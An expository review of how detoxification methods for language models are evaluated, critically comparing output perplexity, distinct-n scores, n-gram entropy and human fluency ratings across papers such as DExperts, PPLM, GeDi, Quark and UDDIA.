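Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, that perplexity depends on features of a text that have little to do with its quality. They report that repeated passages lower perplexity, that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation marks can change it considerably.

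Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a sentence that has already appeared twice is easy to predict a third time. Plain vocabulary and simple grammar also lower perplexity, while a rare but well-chosen word raises it.

Length affects perplexity because perplexity is an average over tokens. Suppose the scorer gives the first token of a continuation a probability of 1/100, because many openings are possible, and every later token 1/10. A two-token continuation then has a perplexity of 31.6, and a 20-token continuation has a perplexity of 11.2. If detoxification makes a model stop earlier, its perplexity can therefore rise without any loss of fluency. The DExperts protocol caps continuations at 20 tokens, which limits differences in length among long continuations but still allows very short ones.

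*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) compared answers by people with answers by ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT's text had lower perplexity under GPT-2 Small, both for whole texts and for single sentences. The paper attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to reproduce common patterns from its training text. Lower perplexity therefore does not necessarily mean better writing. It would make more sense to treat the perplexity of comparable human text as a target, and a score far below it as a warning.

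### The choice of scorer

Which text counts as predictable depends on the scorer's training. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024), a study of controlling the style of text, uses GPT-2 Large as both the generator and the scorer, and cites PPLM as its precedent for using perplexity. This favours the base model, as in the four-continuation example, because the base model's divergence from itself is zero. Any change a method makes to the probabilities adds some divergence, which raises perplexity, although a fall in entropy can lower it by more.

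Scoring with GPT-2 XL gives GPT-2 Large a milder advantage, since the two models belong to the same family and were trained on the same corpus. Liu and colleagues tested the non-toxic expert from DExperts on its own, and its output had a perplexity of 40.61, compared with 25.45 for the base model. Some of the difference may come from worse writing. But the expert was trained on online comments, and GPT-2 XL probably gives even well-written comments a lower probability than the web pages it was trained on.

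Lu and colleagues describe output perplexity, together with a diversity measure, as a proxy for how far a model has moved from the original. This is a more modest claim than saying that perplexity measures fluency, and it fits the derivation better, although it leaves out the entropy term. In the example, the model that always wrote the first continuation had moved furthest from the original but had the lowest perplexity.

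Scores from papers with different scorers or sampling rules are therefore not comparable. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) uses mT5-XL, a multilingual model, to score text in 17 languages. It samples with a nucleus threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.9, which gives likely tokens slightly more probability. Both settings make the output more predictable than under the DExperts protocol, even without detoxification.

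### Mean or median?

Li and colleagues also noticed that their models, including the base models, sometimes produced broken text with extremely high perplexity. They therefore reported medians averaged across languages and put the full distribution in an appendix.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that 24 of a model's 25 continuations have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 2,000. The mean is 99.2 and the median is 20. If all the texts have the same length, averaging their losses before taking the exponential, as in the derivation above, gives 24.0.

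One bad continuation in 25 can raise the mean so much that the whole method looks bad. The median can hide more widespread damage. If ten of the 25 continuations had a perplexity of 2,000 and the rest had 20, the median would still be 20, although 40% of the output would be unreadable. Reporting the mean, the median and the number of unreadable texts together would show whether the damage is widespread or confined to a few texts.

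Li and colleagues detoxified their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to prefer one over the other. Median perplexity rose for all six models, by between 13% for the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM and 37% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. A few broken continuations would hardly move a median, so DPO must have changed typical output, although the scores don't show whether the text became clumsier or just less predictable to mT5-XL. A higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but made perplexity worse.

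### When a detoxified model beats its base model

A detoxified model sometimes appears to write more fluently than the original model, and Quark seems to be an example. Quark scores a model's own samples with Perspective API, sorts them into five groups by toxicity, and trains the model on them. Each group has its own marker token, and placing the least toxic group's marker before a prompt makes toxic continuations rarer. A penalty term discourages the model from departing from its original probabilities. Quark's output perplexity is 12.47, less than half the 25.45 that Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-2 Large.

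However, Lu and colleagues report in their table a perplexity of 11.31 for GPT-2 Large, Quark's base model. Quark raises this by 10%. On prompts from a collection of creative writing, it raises perplexity by about 12%, from 12.99 to 14.49.

The same table is misleading about the older methods. Its perplexities for PPLM, GeDi, DAPT and DExperts come from the DExperts paper, where the base model's perplexity was 25.45, so they are apparently on a different scale from Quark's. The table lists DExperts at 32.41 and Quark at 12.47. DExperts raised perplexity by 27% relative to the base model in its own paper, so Quark is still better, but by much less than those two figures suggest.

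Both papers describe the same prompts, sampling rule and scorer, so the difference between 11.31 and 25.45 probably comes from a detail of the calculation. One guess is that the lower figure comes from averaging losses instead of perplexities, which lowers the result, as the example with 25 continuations shows. Copying results between papers can also introduce errors. In a separate experiment on positive sentiment, DExperts has a perplexity of 45.83 in its original paper but 25.83 in *Quark*, apparently because of a typing error.

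Under the DExperts protocol, text from UDDIA, the method Yang and colleagues proposed, has a perplexity of 22.64, compared with 25.45 for its base model, GPT-2 Large. UDDIA also lowers the toxicity probability from 52.0% to 18.9%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the toxicity classifier may steer the model towards text that is more natural as well as less toxic.

UDDIA's generation method offers another explanation. At each token, it uses PPLM's toxicity classifier to adjust a small set of weights in the upper half of the model's layers. When a continuation is complete, the original model, GPT-2 Large, computes its perplexity. If this is above a threshold, UDDIA regenerates the whole continuation, adjusting fewer layers. It stops when the perplexity is low enough or no layers remain to adjust, and returns the attempt with the lowest perplexity. UDDIA thus selects its output by almost the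 same measure that the researchers use to evaluate it, which is perplexity under GPT-2 XL.

The results depend on the threshold, as we would expect from this explanation. UDDIA's perplexity is 22.64 at a threshold of 30 and rises to 26.92 at 40, slightly worse than the base model's. Yang and colleagues found that, without any retries, perplexity was much higher when they adjusted enough layers to reduce toxicity substantially. Human raters also rated UDDIA slightly less fluent than the base model.

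The base model's output perplexity would also fall if it could regenerate high-perplexity continuations. In the four-continuation example, the third continuation has a perplexity of 5 and the fourth has a perplexity of 10. A filter that rejected everything above 5 would remove the fourth and lower output perplexity from 3.60 to 3.21, without using any information about toxicity. A fairer test of UDDIA would give the base model the same number of attempts and the same threshold.

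Selection may not be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of UDDIA that reduces social bias and, by their description, does not use the retries. On 175 pairs of prompts that differ in gender, its perplexity was 22.68, compared with 24.57 for the base model. On the prompts they designed for testing gender bias, its perplexity was higher than the base model's, at 12.66 compared with 11.35. So the adjustments alone can lower perplexity on some prompts, but the drop could reflect lower entropy as easily as better writing.

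Yang and colleagues also average perplexity with toxicity probability, in percent, as an indicator of overall quality. Lower is better, and UDDIA at a threshold of 30 scores 20.8, compared with 22.6 for DExperts. The average counts one point of perplexity the same as one percentage point of toxicity probability, a weighting with no obvious justification. Doubling the weight on toxicity would put DExperts ahead.

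### The 2026 study of effectiveness and fluency

Despite these problems, output perplexity is still widely used. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for checking fluency in studies of steering, a family of methods that change a model's hidden states while it generates text. The paper tests whether output perplexity is suitable for this purpose.

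The researchers compared three steering methods with fine-tuning and with plain instructions in the prompt. The models had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, and each came in versions with and without training to follow instructions. In the main experiments, the researchers tried to make the models write about a given concept, such as carrots, and in others they tried to reduce toxicity. They used OLMo2-13B to compute perplexity and a larger model, OLMo2-32B, to rate fluency from 0 to 2. To check the ratings, they scored about 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency scores matched the larger model's in 1,004 of 1,188 cases.

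Across 48 combinations of model and method, the Spearman correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0. This statistic compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, so if low perplexity reliably indicated fluent text, it would be close to −1. Five examples from the paper suggest what went wrong:

| Generated text | Perplexity under OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated with small variations | 4.29 |
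| Two plain sentences about carrots as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| A literary sentence about a young rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity, and a correct question has the highest. Macocco and colleagues explain that the question puts "carrot" in an unusual context and is too short for its other words to offset the surprise. Steering often lowered perplexity by making models repeat the target word, while fine-tuning tended to raise it by producing more original sentences.

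Perplexity may still be informative when the correlation is zero. A low score can come from clear writing or repetition, and a high score from original writing or nonsense. A rank correlation can miss a relationship that changes direction. Very high and very low scores may still be good reasons to read the text.

The ratio of different words to total words in each text correlated much better, at 0.81. But the instructions for rating fluency gave repetitive text as an example of the lowest score, so a measure of repetition had an advantage. Macocco and colleagues doubt whether the ratio would be sensitive enough for methods that do subtler damage.

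They conclude that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging individual texts. Their result gives little support to the first claim. The 48 values behind the correlation are averages over many texts, so perplexity failed to rank combinations of model and method.

It is less certain how far the finding applies to detoxification, because the fluency correlations come from the experiments on adding a concept. A model that has to write about carrots can succeed by repeating the word "carrot", but a detoxified model has no particular word to repeat. It might fall back on a few harmless phrases, which would also have low perplexity. But if detoxification makes a model produce unintelligible text, as RMU did on toxic prompts, output perplexity should rise sharply and reveal the damage.

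## What do distinct n-gram scores show about diversity?

Output perplexity can fall when a model repeats itself, so researchers usually also report a measure of variety, most often distinct-n. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used distinct-n in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to test chatbots that gave dull replies to almost everything. In one test, four stock phrases, including "I don't know", made up 32% of a model's responses.

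Distinct-1 is the number of different single words in all of a model's replies, divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the same total. The division keeps long replies from scoring higher just for being long. Later papers added distinct-3, for three-word sequences.

Suppose a model writes three five-word continuations of the prompt "On Saturday we went to". The table compares a varied set with a repetitive one.

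| Continuations | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the beach with my sister"; "a concert in the park"; "visit friends in another town" | 13/15 = 0.87 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| "the beach with my sister"; "the beach with my brother"; "the beach with my friends" | 7/15 = 0.47 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

The first set never repeats a three-word sequence, but its Dist-3 is only 0.60 because the formula divides by the number of words, and a five-word text contains only three such sequences. If continuations average L words, Dist-2 cannot exceed 1 − 1/L and Dist-3 cannot exceed 1 − 2/L. At an average of 20 words, the limits are 0.95 and 0.90. Some researchers divide by the number of n-word sequences instead, which would give the first set a Dist-3 of 1.

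### Why length matters

Dividing by the number of words does not remove the effect of length. Each extra word raises the total, but raises the count of different words only if it is new. If a model draws at random from 1,000 equally common words, its average Dist-1 is 0.95 for 100 words of text, 0.63 for 1,000 and 0.10 for 10,000.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found the same sharp decline in film subtitles and in artificial text with a fixed word distribution. They proposed dividing the number of different words, N, by the number that a random draw of the same length would contain. For C words in total and a vocabulary of V equally likely words, this gives the expectation-adjusted score

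$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The imaginary model would score about 1 at all three lengths. Liu, Sabour and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue methods. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.62 for the adjusted score and 0.42 for the original. On subtitles, the correlations were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.62. Ten methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The correction also assumes, unrealistically, that all words are equally common, and on Twitter text the adjusted score still fell as length increased.

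*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the adjusted version for the same reason, though it reports that the original score is still widely used.

### Distinct-n in the DExperts experiments

In the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues pooled the 25 continuations of each prompt, calculated the three scores and averaged them over prompts. The table lists the results with output perplexity. "Anti-expert only" is a version of DExperts that uses the base model in place of the non-toxic expert.

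| Model | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (base) | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 40.61 |
| DAPT | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 38.20 |
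| DExperts, medium helpers | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.51 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.41 |

Six of the eight detoxified models stay within 0.03 of the base model on all three distinct n-gram scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that DExperts with medium or large helpers fully preserves diversity.

The anti-expert-only version is the exception. Its Dist-1 matches the base model's but its Dist-3 is 0.12 lower, so it probably repeats whole phrases or often stops early. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to a less effective contrast between the two models. In the full method, the expert and anti-expert were both trained on online comments, so the general style of comments largely cancels out. Without the expert, the method compares a model trained on web pages with one trained on toxic comments, so it favours any word that is more common on web pages, even if the difference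 is unrelated to toxicity.

GeDi raises Dist-1 by 0.04 but lowers Dist-3 by 0.02. Shorter continuations would produce this pattern, because they repeat common words like "the" and "of" less often and also lower the maximum possible Dist-3. They would also raise output perplexity. This explanation is only a guess, since the table does not include lengths, but a higher Dist-1 is weak evidence of more varied writing because shorter text can also raise it.

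Dist-3 may be too blunt to separate the other methods. The base model's score of 0.85 is already close to the limit of about 0.90 for continuations of at most 20 tokens, which means that at least 94% of its three-word sequences are different. Random sampling also varies the wording, even if the model's outputs cover only a few ideas. The six similar rows are therefore good evidence that those methods did not make the model repeat itself word for word, but much weaker evidence that they preserved the range of its content.

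### What counting word sequences cannot detect

A model can get high distinct n-gram scores while repeating one idea in different words. For example, three more continuations of the Saturday prompt could be "the beach for a swim", "bathe in salty coastal water" and "splash around at our seaside". All three describe the same outing, but no word appears twice, so Dist-1 is 1.00, higher than for the earlier set about the beach, the concert and the visit to friends. Dist-2 and Dist-3 are the same for both sets.

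The scores also don't measure whether the words make sense. If we reverse the word order of every continuation, so that the first becomes "sister my with beach the", all three scores stay the same, because different sequences are still different when reversed. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score close to the maximum.

The DExperts protocol can also miss a loss of topics, because it scores each prompt's continuations separately. If a detoxified model responded to all 10,000 prompts with the same 25 sentences about the weather, it would still score well on every prompt as long as those sentences used different words. Pooling continuations from many prompts would reveal the repetition, but the larger pool would also lower every model's scores.

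Even in the original chatbot experiments, higher distinct-n scores did not mean better replies. A machine-translation system adapted to conversation had a distinct-2 of 0.351, compared with 0.270 for the best method that Li, Galley and colleagues proposed, but human judges preferred the replies from the proposed method. The researchers had told the judges to favour replies that were specific to the conversation, which distinct-n does not measure.

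### Reading diversity together with perplexity

Distinct-n is a rough indicator of the entropy term in output perplexity. If perplexity falls while distinct-n holds steady, the text has probably moved closer to the scoring model's distribution. If both fall, the model may just be repeating itself. If both rise, the writing could be more inventive or more random, and someone has to read the text to tell which.

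A recent example is UNIDETOX, a method that Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, tested with both measures. It generates text that GPT-2 XL considers likely but a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL considers unlikely, and then fine-tunes other models on that text. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, compared UNIDETOX with their own method, HSPD, which instructs a language model to rewrite hate speech without the abuse and fine-tunes on the rewritten text. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, with perplexity under LLaMA2-7B and toxicity scores from a classifier called Detoxify:

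| Model | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (base) | 0.54 | 17.53 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| UNIDETOX | 0.42 | 11.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| HSPD | 0.18 | 21.45 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

UNIDETOX lowers GPT-2 XL's perplexity by 36%, but it also lowers Dist-3 by 20%, so at least part of the apparent improvement in fluency probably comes from reduced variety. HSPD lowers toxicity much further, but it cuts Dist-3 by more than half and raises perplexity by 22%. Less varied text should be easier to predict, so the higher perplexity suggests that HSPD's output has moved well away from text to which LLaMA2-7B assigns high probability.

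Shao and colleagues treat toxicity as the core result and list perplexity, distinct-n and accuracy as "reference metrics". They call the loss of generation quality slight, which is hard to reconcile with the Dist-3 figures, but they acknowledge that strong detoxification can make output conservative or template-like.

Another of their experiments suggests that removing abuse is not the main cause of the lost diversity. When they used plain instructions to rewrite the hate speech, without the rest of HSPD, the fine-tuned model's toxicity probability fell only from 0.54 to 0.48, but its Dist-3 fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The loss of diversity was more than half as large as with full HSPD, while the reduction in toxicity was a sixth as large. Fine-tuning on a small set of machine-written texts (640 for HSPD) may be enough to narrow a model's output.

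The base model's Dist-3 of 0.46 is also far below the 0.85 that Liu and colleagues reported for the smaller GPT-2 Large. Both papers describe generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens with the same nucleus threshold, but the prompts differ, and some detail of the calculation may too. Like output perplexity, Dist-3 scores are best compared with the base model's score in the same experiment.

### Diversity of the training text

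Researchers also use distinct-n to measure the diversity of fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues did this for SGEAT, in which the base model generates its own training documents. When they started each document with a fixed, hand-written prompt, such as a statement that the following text is kind and respectful, the corpus had a Dist-3 of 0.159. Without a prompt, Dist-3 was 0.615, close to the 0.670 of the OpenWebText documents used for comparison.

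The more varied corpus also reduced toxicity more. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the unprompted text lowered its toxicity probability from 59% to 38%, while fine-tuning it on text generated with the best hand-written prompt lowered it to 42%. Cleaner training text does not explain the difference, because the unprompted text had a higher average toxicity score after filtering (0.05, compared with 0.03 for the prompted text).

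Wang and colleagues found support for the same conclusion in an extreme case, a corpus generated from the single prompt whose continuations were least toxic. The corpus had an average toxicity score of only 0.0004, but the model fine-tuned on it had a toxicity probability of 52%. A corpus generated from thousands of prompts scored 0.07 before filtering, and fine-tuning on it lowered the probability to 37%. They suggest that varied documents cover more of what the model might write, so fine-tuning changes more of its behaviour.

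Diverse training text is not enough to detoxify a model, however. The OpenWebText documents were more varied and less toxic than the unprompted text, but fine-tuning on them only lowered toxicity probability to 43%. A diverse corpus also does not guarantee that the model's output will be diverse. HSPD's rewriting slightly raised the Dist-3 of the hate-speech corpus, from 0.724 to 0.742, but when Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a sample of the rewritten corpus, the model's Dist-3 fell by half.

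### Entropy of word sequences

Some recent papers replace distinct-n with the entropy of n-gram frequencies, which also reflects how often each sequence occurs. Suppose two texts each contain eight two-word sequences, four of them different. In the first text, each of the four occurs twice. In the second, one occurs five times and the others once each. Distinct-2 is the same for both, but the entropy is 2 bits for the first and about 1.55 bits for the second, because one sequence makes up most of the second text.

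*Projecting Out the Malice* combines the entropies of two-word and three-word sequences:

$$H=\frac{2H_2+4H_3}{3},\qquad H_n=-\sum_{s} p_n(s)\,\log_2 p_n(s)$$

Here pₙ(s) is the share of all n-word sequences that are s. The paper's formula subtracts the three-word entropy instead of adding it, but this must be a mistake, since subtracting it would give text with more varied three-word sequences a lower score.

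Supervised safety fine-tuning lowered the entropy of Qwen3-14B-base's output from 5.586 to 5.199, a loss of diversity that held-out perplexity did not show. Perplexity on Wikipedia improved slightly, from 9.67 to 9.53. The paper's own method, GLOSS, which removes directions associated with toxicity from the model's weights, raised perplexity to 10.14 but lowered entropy less, to 5.423. GLOSS also reduced the average toxicity score from 0.469 to 0.214, while fine-tuning reduced it only to 0.416.

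Entropy also depends on length, but it tends to rise as texts get longer, while distinct-n tends to fall. Eight different sequences have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4, so a model can raise its score by writing more. *Projecting Out the Malice* misleadingly calls the measure "fluency", even though writing every text backwards would leave the entropy unchanged.

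## What differences do human raters notice?

Writing every text backwards doesn't change distinct-n or n-gram entropy, but a human reader would notice immediately. Many detoxification papers therefore also report human ratings of fluency, in which people either score single texts on a scale or choose the better of two.

### Ratings and choices

On a rating scale, raters give each text its own score, for example from 1 to 5. The averages show how good the text is, as well as which model did better. But scores can drift from one batch of texts to the next. In three separate comparisons by Dathathri and colleagues, raters gave PPLM's topic-controlled text average fluency scores of 3.52, 3.61 and 3.87. The samples may have differed, but this range of 0.35 is larger than the gap between PPLM and the base model in the same study. Ratings from different batches, let alone different papers, are therefore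 hard to compare.

Asking raters to choose between two texts avoids much of this drift because they see both at once. However, their choices don't measure absolute quality, since a model can win most of its pairs with poor text if its rival's text is worse.

The last of the five studies in the table tests ADLM, which *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022) proposes as an alternative to DExperts that needs less computation. ADLM adds one trained layer to GPT-2 and leaves the original weights unchanged. It uses this layer to compute two scores for each candidate token, one for toxic and one for non-toxic writing, and penalises tokens that fit toxic writing better.

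| Study | What raters did | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues, sentiment control | Rated fluency from 1 to 5 | 90 texts per model | Base model 3.54, PPLM 2.79 |
| Krause and colleagues | Rated linguistic quality from 1 to 4 | 100 texts per model | Base model 3.23, GeDi 3.44 and 3.25 (two versions) |
| Liu and colleagues | Chose the more fluent and the more topical of two texts | 960 pairs, 240 of them against the base model | DExperts as fluent as the base model |
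| Welbl and colleagues | Answered yes, somewhat or no on grammar, comprehensibility and consistency | 300 texts per setting | Grammar 0.98 for the base model, 0.97 to 0.98 after detoxification |
| Kwak and colleagues | Rated grammar, coherence and fluency from 1 to 5 | 20 texts per model | ADLM more fluent than DExperts and GeDi; no base model |

The meaning of "fluency" varies across these studies. Kwak and colleagues told raters that a fluency score of 1 meant the text made no sense and 4 meant it was understandable, which is closer to comprehensibility. Their middle score for coherence was "similar topic but not fluent", so raters had to consider fluency there too. Liu and colleagues defined a topical continuation as natural, relevant and logically connected to the prompt. Welbl and colleagues separated the questions most clearly. By their definitions, a grammatical text has well-formed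 sentences, a comprehensible one has no contradictions or absurd combinations such as "yellow sounds", and a consistent one keeps the prompt's topic and style.

Text length also affects which differences raters can notice. The DExperts and ADLM continuations had at most 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, which is too short to show whether a model repeats itself or becomes incoherent over a paragraph. Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and cut each text at its last complete sentence. Raters therefore didn't have to judge fragments, but they also didn't see any broken endings the model might have produced.

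### A loss that perplexity missed

PPLM's main results include no human fluency ratings for detoxification, but the ratings for sentiment control are a reasonable guide. Dathathri and colleagues steered the model with a small trained classifier in both tasks and used similar settings. For sentiment, the average fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 when PPLM shifted the hidden states. Output perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8. Dist-1 and Dist-2 fell slightly, and Dist-3 stayed at 0.86.

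With 90 texts per model, a drop of 0.75 is about four and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The raters noticed damage that did not show up in perplexity at all.

The full version of PPLM generates several texts, discards repetitive ones and returns the one its classifier scores highest. Raters gave it a fluency of 3.29, compared with 3.65 for the base model with the same selection procedure. The difference of 0.36 points is a little over twice the standard error. Dathathri and colleagues describe PPLM's fluency as similar to the 3.54 of the base model without selection, but that comparison is less fair because discarding repetitive texts would help any model.

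Topic control reduced fluency less. Shifting the hidden states lowered the rating from 3.60 to 3.39, or from 3.68 to 3.52 with the selection procedure. How much PPLM reduces fluency therefore depends on what it steers towards, and neither set of ratings can replace a direct test on detoxification.

### When raters find no difference

A small study can easily miss a real loss of quality. If scores have a standard deviation of s and each model has n texts, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

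$$\mathrm{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level if the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. With s = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.11, so the smallest difference a study would reliably detect is about 0.32.

GeDi's ratings come from a study of this size. The better of its two versions scored 0.21 points above the base model for quality, which Krause and colleagues point out was the highest score of all. When they used GeDi to steer GPT-2 towards business news, quality was 0.23 points lower, and they describe quality across their topics as similar. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that GeDi did no large damage under the conditions tested, which were greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated words.

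GeDi's detoxification model at first produced very short samples that broke off mid-sentence, apparently because stopping early was the surest way to avoid toxic text. Krause and colleagues corrected this by setting the model's starting probabilities to favor non-toxic text. They chose settings partly by looking at the output, so the raters saw a version already adjusted to avoid a fault they would have noticed.

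Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 non-toxic prompts. They drew two pairs of continuations per prompt for each comparison, 960 pairs in total, and three crowdworkers judged each pair. The raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, although DExperts' output had 27% higher perplexity. They also judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic than DExperts.

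However, only 240 pairs include the base model. If readers actually prefer the base model's text 55% of the time, and each pair gives one verdict, a study with 240 pairs has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. It would need almost 800 pairs for an 80% chance. The "equally fluent" result therefore rules out a large loss of fluency, but not a small one.

Pairwise results also depend on whether raters can declare a tie. For example, raters might see no difference in 160 of 240 pairs, prefer the base model in 48 and prefer the detoxified model in 32. If they have to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, the expected split is 128 to 112 in favour of the base model, or 53% to 47%. If they can declare a tie, the remaining 80 pairs split 60% to 40%. Forced choices therefore make the same preference look weaker.

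A tie between two texts can mean that both are good or both are bad. When Dathathri and colleagues asked which of two texts better matched a topic or sentiment, they let raters answer "both" or "neither", which separates the two cases. A fluency comparison could offer the same options.

Raters may also let a text's content affect their judgement of its fluency. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer GPT-2 towards positive continuations of negative prompts. Raters found DExperts more fluent than GPT-2, even though its output perplexity for positive steering was 45.83, compared with 29.28 for GPT-2. The text may have been more fluent, but raters may also have scored it higher because it was pleasant. The same could happen in detoxification studies, where raters often judge toxicity and fluency on the same form.

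### Fluent writing from a model that predicts badly

Welbl and colleagues' raters noticed almost no difference in text quality, although the strictest data filter raised the same model's perplexity on Wikipedia by 31%. At least three raters, from a pool of 49, judged each text. In the paper's text, Welbl and colleagues report that the largest differences from the base model were 1% for comprehensibility, 4% for grammar and 1% for consistency. Their table instead shows a difference of four percentage points in consistency and at most one point in grammar, so they probably swapped the two numbers.

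| Model | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05, plus output filter | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| PPLM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The largest change is an improvement in consistency, from 0.92 to 0.96 with PPLM. This may be partly because Welbl and colleagues removed PPLM's most repetitive samples before the raters saw them. As in the original PPLM experiments, the ratings therefore apply to PPLM combined with a clean-up step.

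A model trained on filtered data can have higher perplexity and still get good ratings, because perplexity is measured on held-out text that includes subjects the filter removed, while raters see only the model's own short continuations, which can be fluent without touching on those subjects. Nucleus sampling also helps the ratings because it excludes the least likely words, so a model with poor estimates for rare words can still write well with common ones.

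The ratings may also be too coarse to show moderate damage. The base model already received 98% of the maximum score for grammar, which leaves little room to improve on it or to distinguish between methods. Having raters judge the 417-million-parameter model too would have been useful, because its held-out loss was close to that of the strictly filtered model. If they could not tell its text from that of the 1.4-billion-parameter base model, their failure to notice the filter's effect would be weak evidence that the filter did no harm.

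Consistency has more room to fall, and it is two or three points lower in the filtered models. We would expect a drop if filtering reduced coverage, because a model trained on less text about a subject is more likely to stray from it. But with 300 texts per setting, the standard error of the difference could be as large as about two points.

How much raters agree about quality is also unknown. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Welbl and colleagues report an alpha of 0.48 for toxicity across all their models, but none for the quality questions. A high percentage of agreement would not show that raters detect differences in quality, because two raters who each answer "yes" to 98% of texts at random would agree on about 96% of them.

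### Better ratings despite higher perplexity

Perplexity and human judgement conflict most sharply for ADLM. Kwak and colleagues state that ADLM's perplexity is 109% higher than that of DExperts, but their table gives 159.66 for ADLM and 95.58 for DExperts, a difference of 67%. The 109% appears to be ADLM's increase over GPT-2 on a subset of the texts, where the increase for DExperts is 53%. On the full set, GPT-2's perplexity is 59.13 and GeDi's is 201.07.

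In the human evaluation, 45 participants rated one continuation from each of ADLM, DExperts and GeDi for 20 prompts. They gave ADLM significantly higher scores for grammar and fluency and a lower score for toxicity. Coherence scores did not differ significantly.

Kwak and colleagues attribute most of the extra perplexity to incoherent text, which ADLM writes to avoid continuing toxic prompts in a toxic way. They add that higher perplexity need not mean lower quality, and cite the ratings as evidence. This is partly plausible, since avoiding predictable abuse can raise perplexity without making the writing worse. But incoherence does lower quality, and they acknowledge elsewhere that it makes ADLM less fluent than the original model.

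In one of their incoherent examples, the opening is about what even the best musical instruments and recording equipment will do, and ADLM continues "have no choice but to respond to Ms. Granger's report". The continuation abandons the topic, so a scorer such as GPT-2 XL would assign it a low probability, but a rater asked about grammar would find little wrong with it.

The ratings can't confirm the explanation, because the two evaluations used different prompts. The toxicity figures listed beside the perplexities match ADLM's results on toxic prompts, whereas the raters' 20 prompts came from a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic. A proper test would compare perplexity and ratings on the same texts, separately for each kind of prompt. It would also include GPT-2, since beating two other detoxified models does not show that detoxification preserved the quality of the text.

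A few very bad texts could also explain why the results seem to conflict. Suppose that 98% of a model's continuations have a perplexity of 80 and 2% are nonsense with a perplexity of 4,000. The mean is then 158, close to ADLM's, but a random sample of 20 continuations has a two-in-three chance of containing no nonsense. Adding raters would not help, because the study's 45 participants already give precise scores for these 20 texts, and 20 texts are weak evidence about everything a model writes.

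### Models as raters

Unlike other fluency studies, human evaluation of detoxification requires raters to read abuse. In a survey by Welbl and colleagues, about 62% of annotators reported at some point that the task affected their well-being more negatively than similar work without toxic text. Careful studies are also expensive, which encourages small samples. *LingGen* (2024), a study of controlling linguistic features of text, had two members of the researchers' institution rate the output for 40 prompts. Its method received the highest fluency score, although some competitors had slightly lower perplexity.

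By 2026, some researchers had replaced human raters with a language model that follows a written rubric. The rubric in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) runs from 0 for "word salad" to 4 for writing as good as a skilled human's. A score of 1 means grammatical errors obscure the meaning, and 2 means the text is understandable but awkward. Each level has a description and an example sentence.

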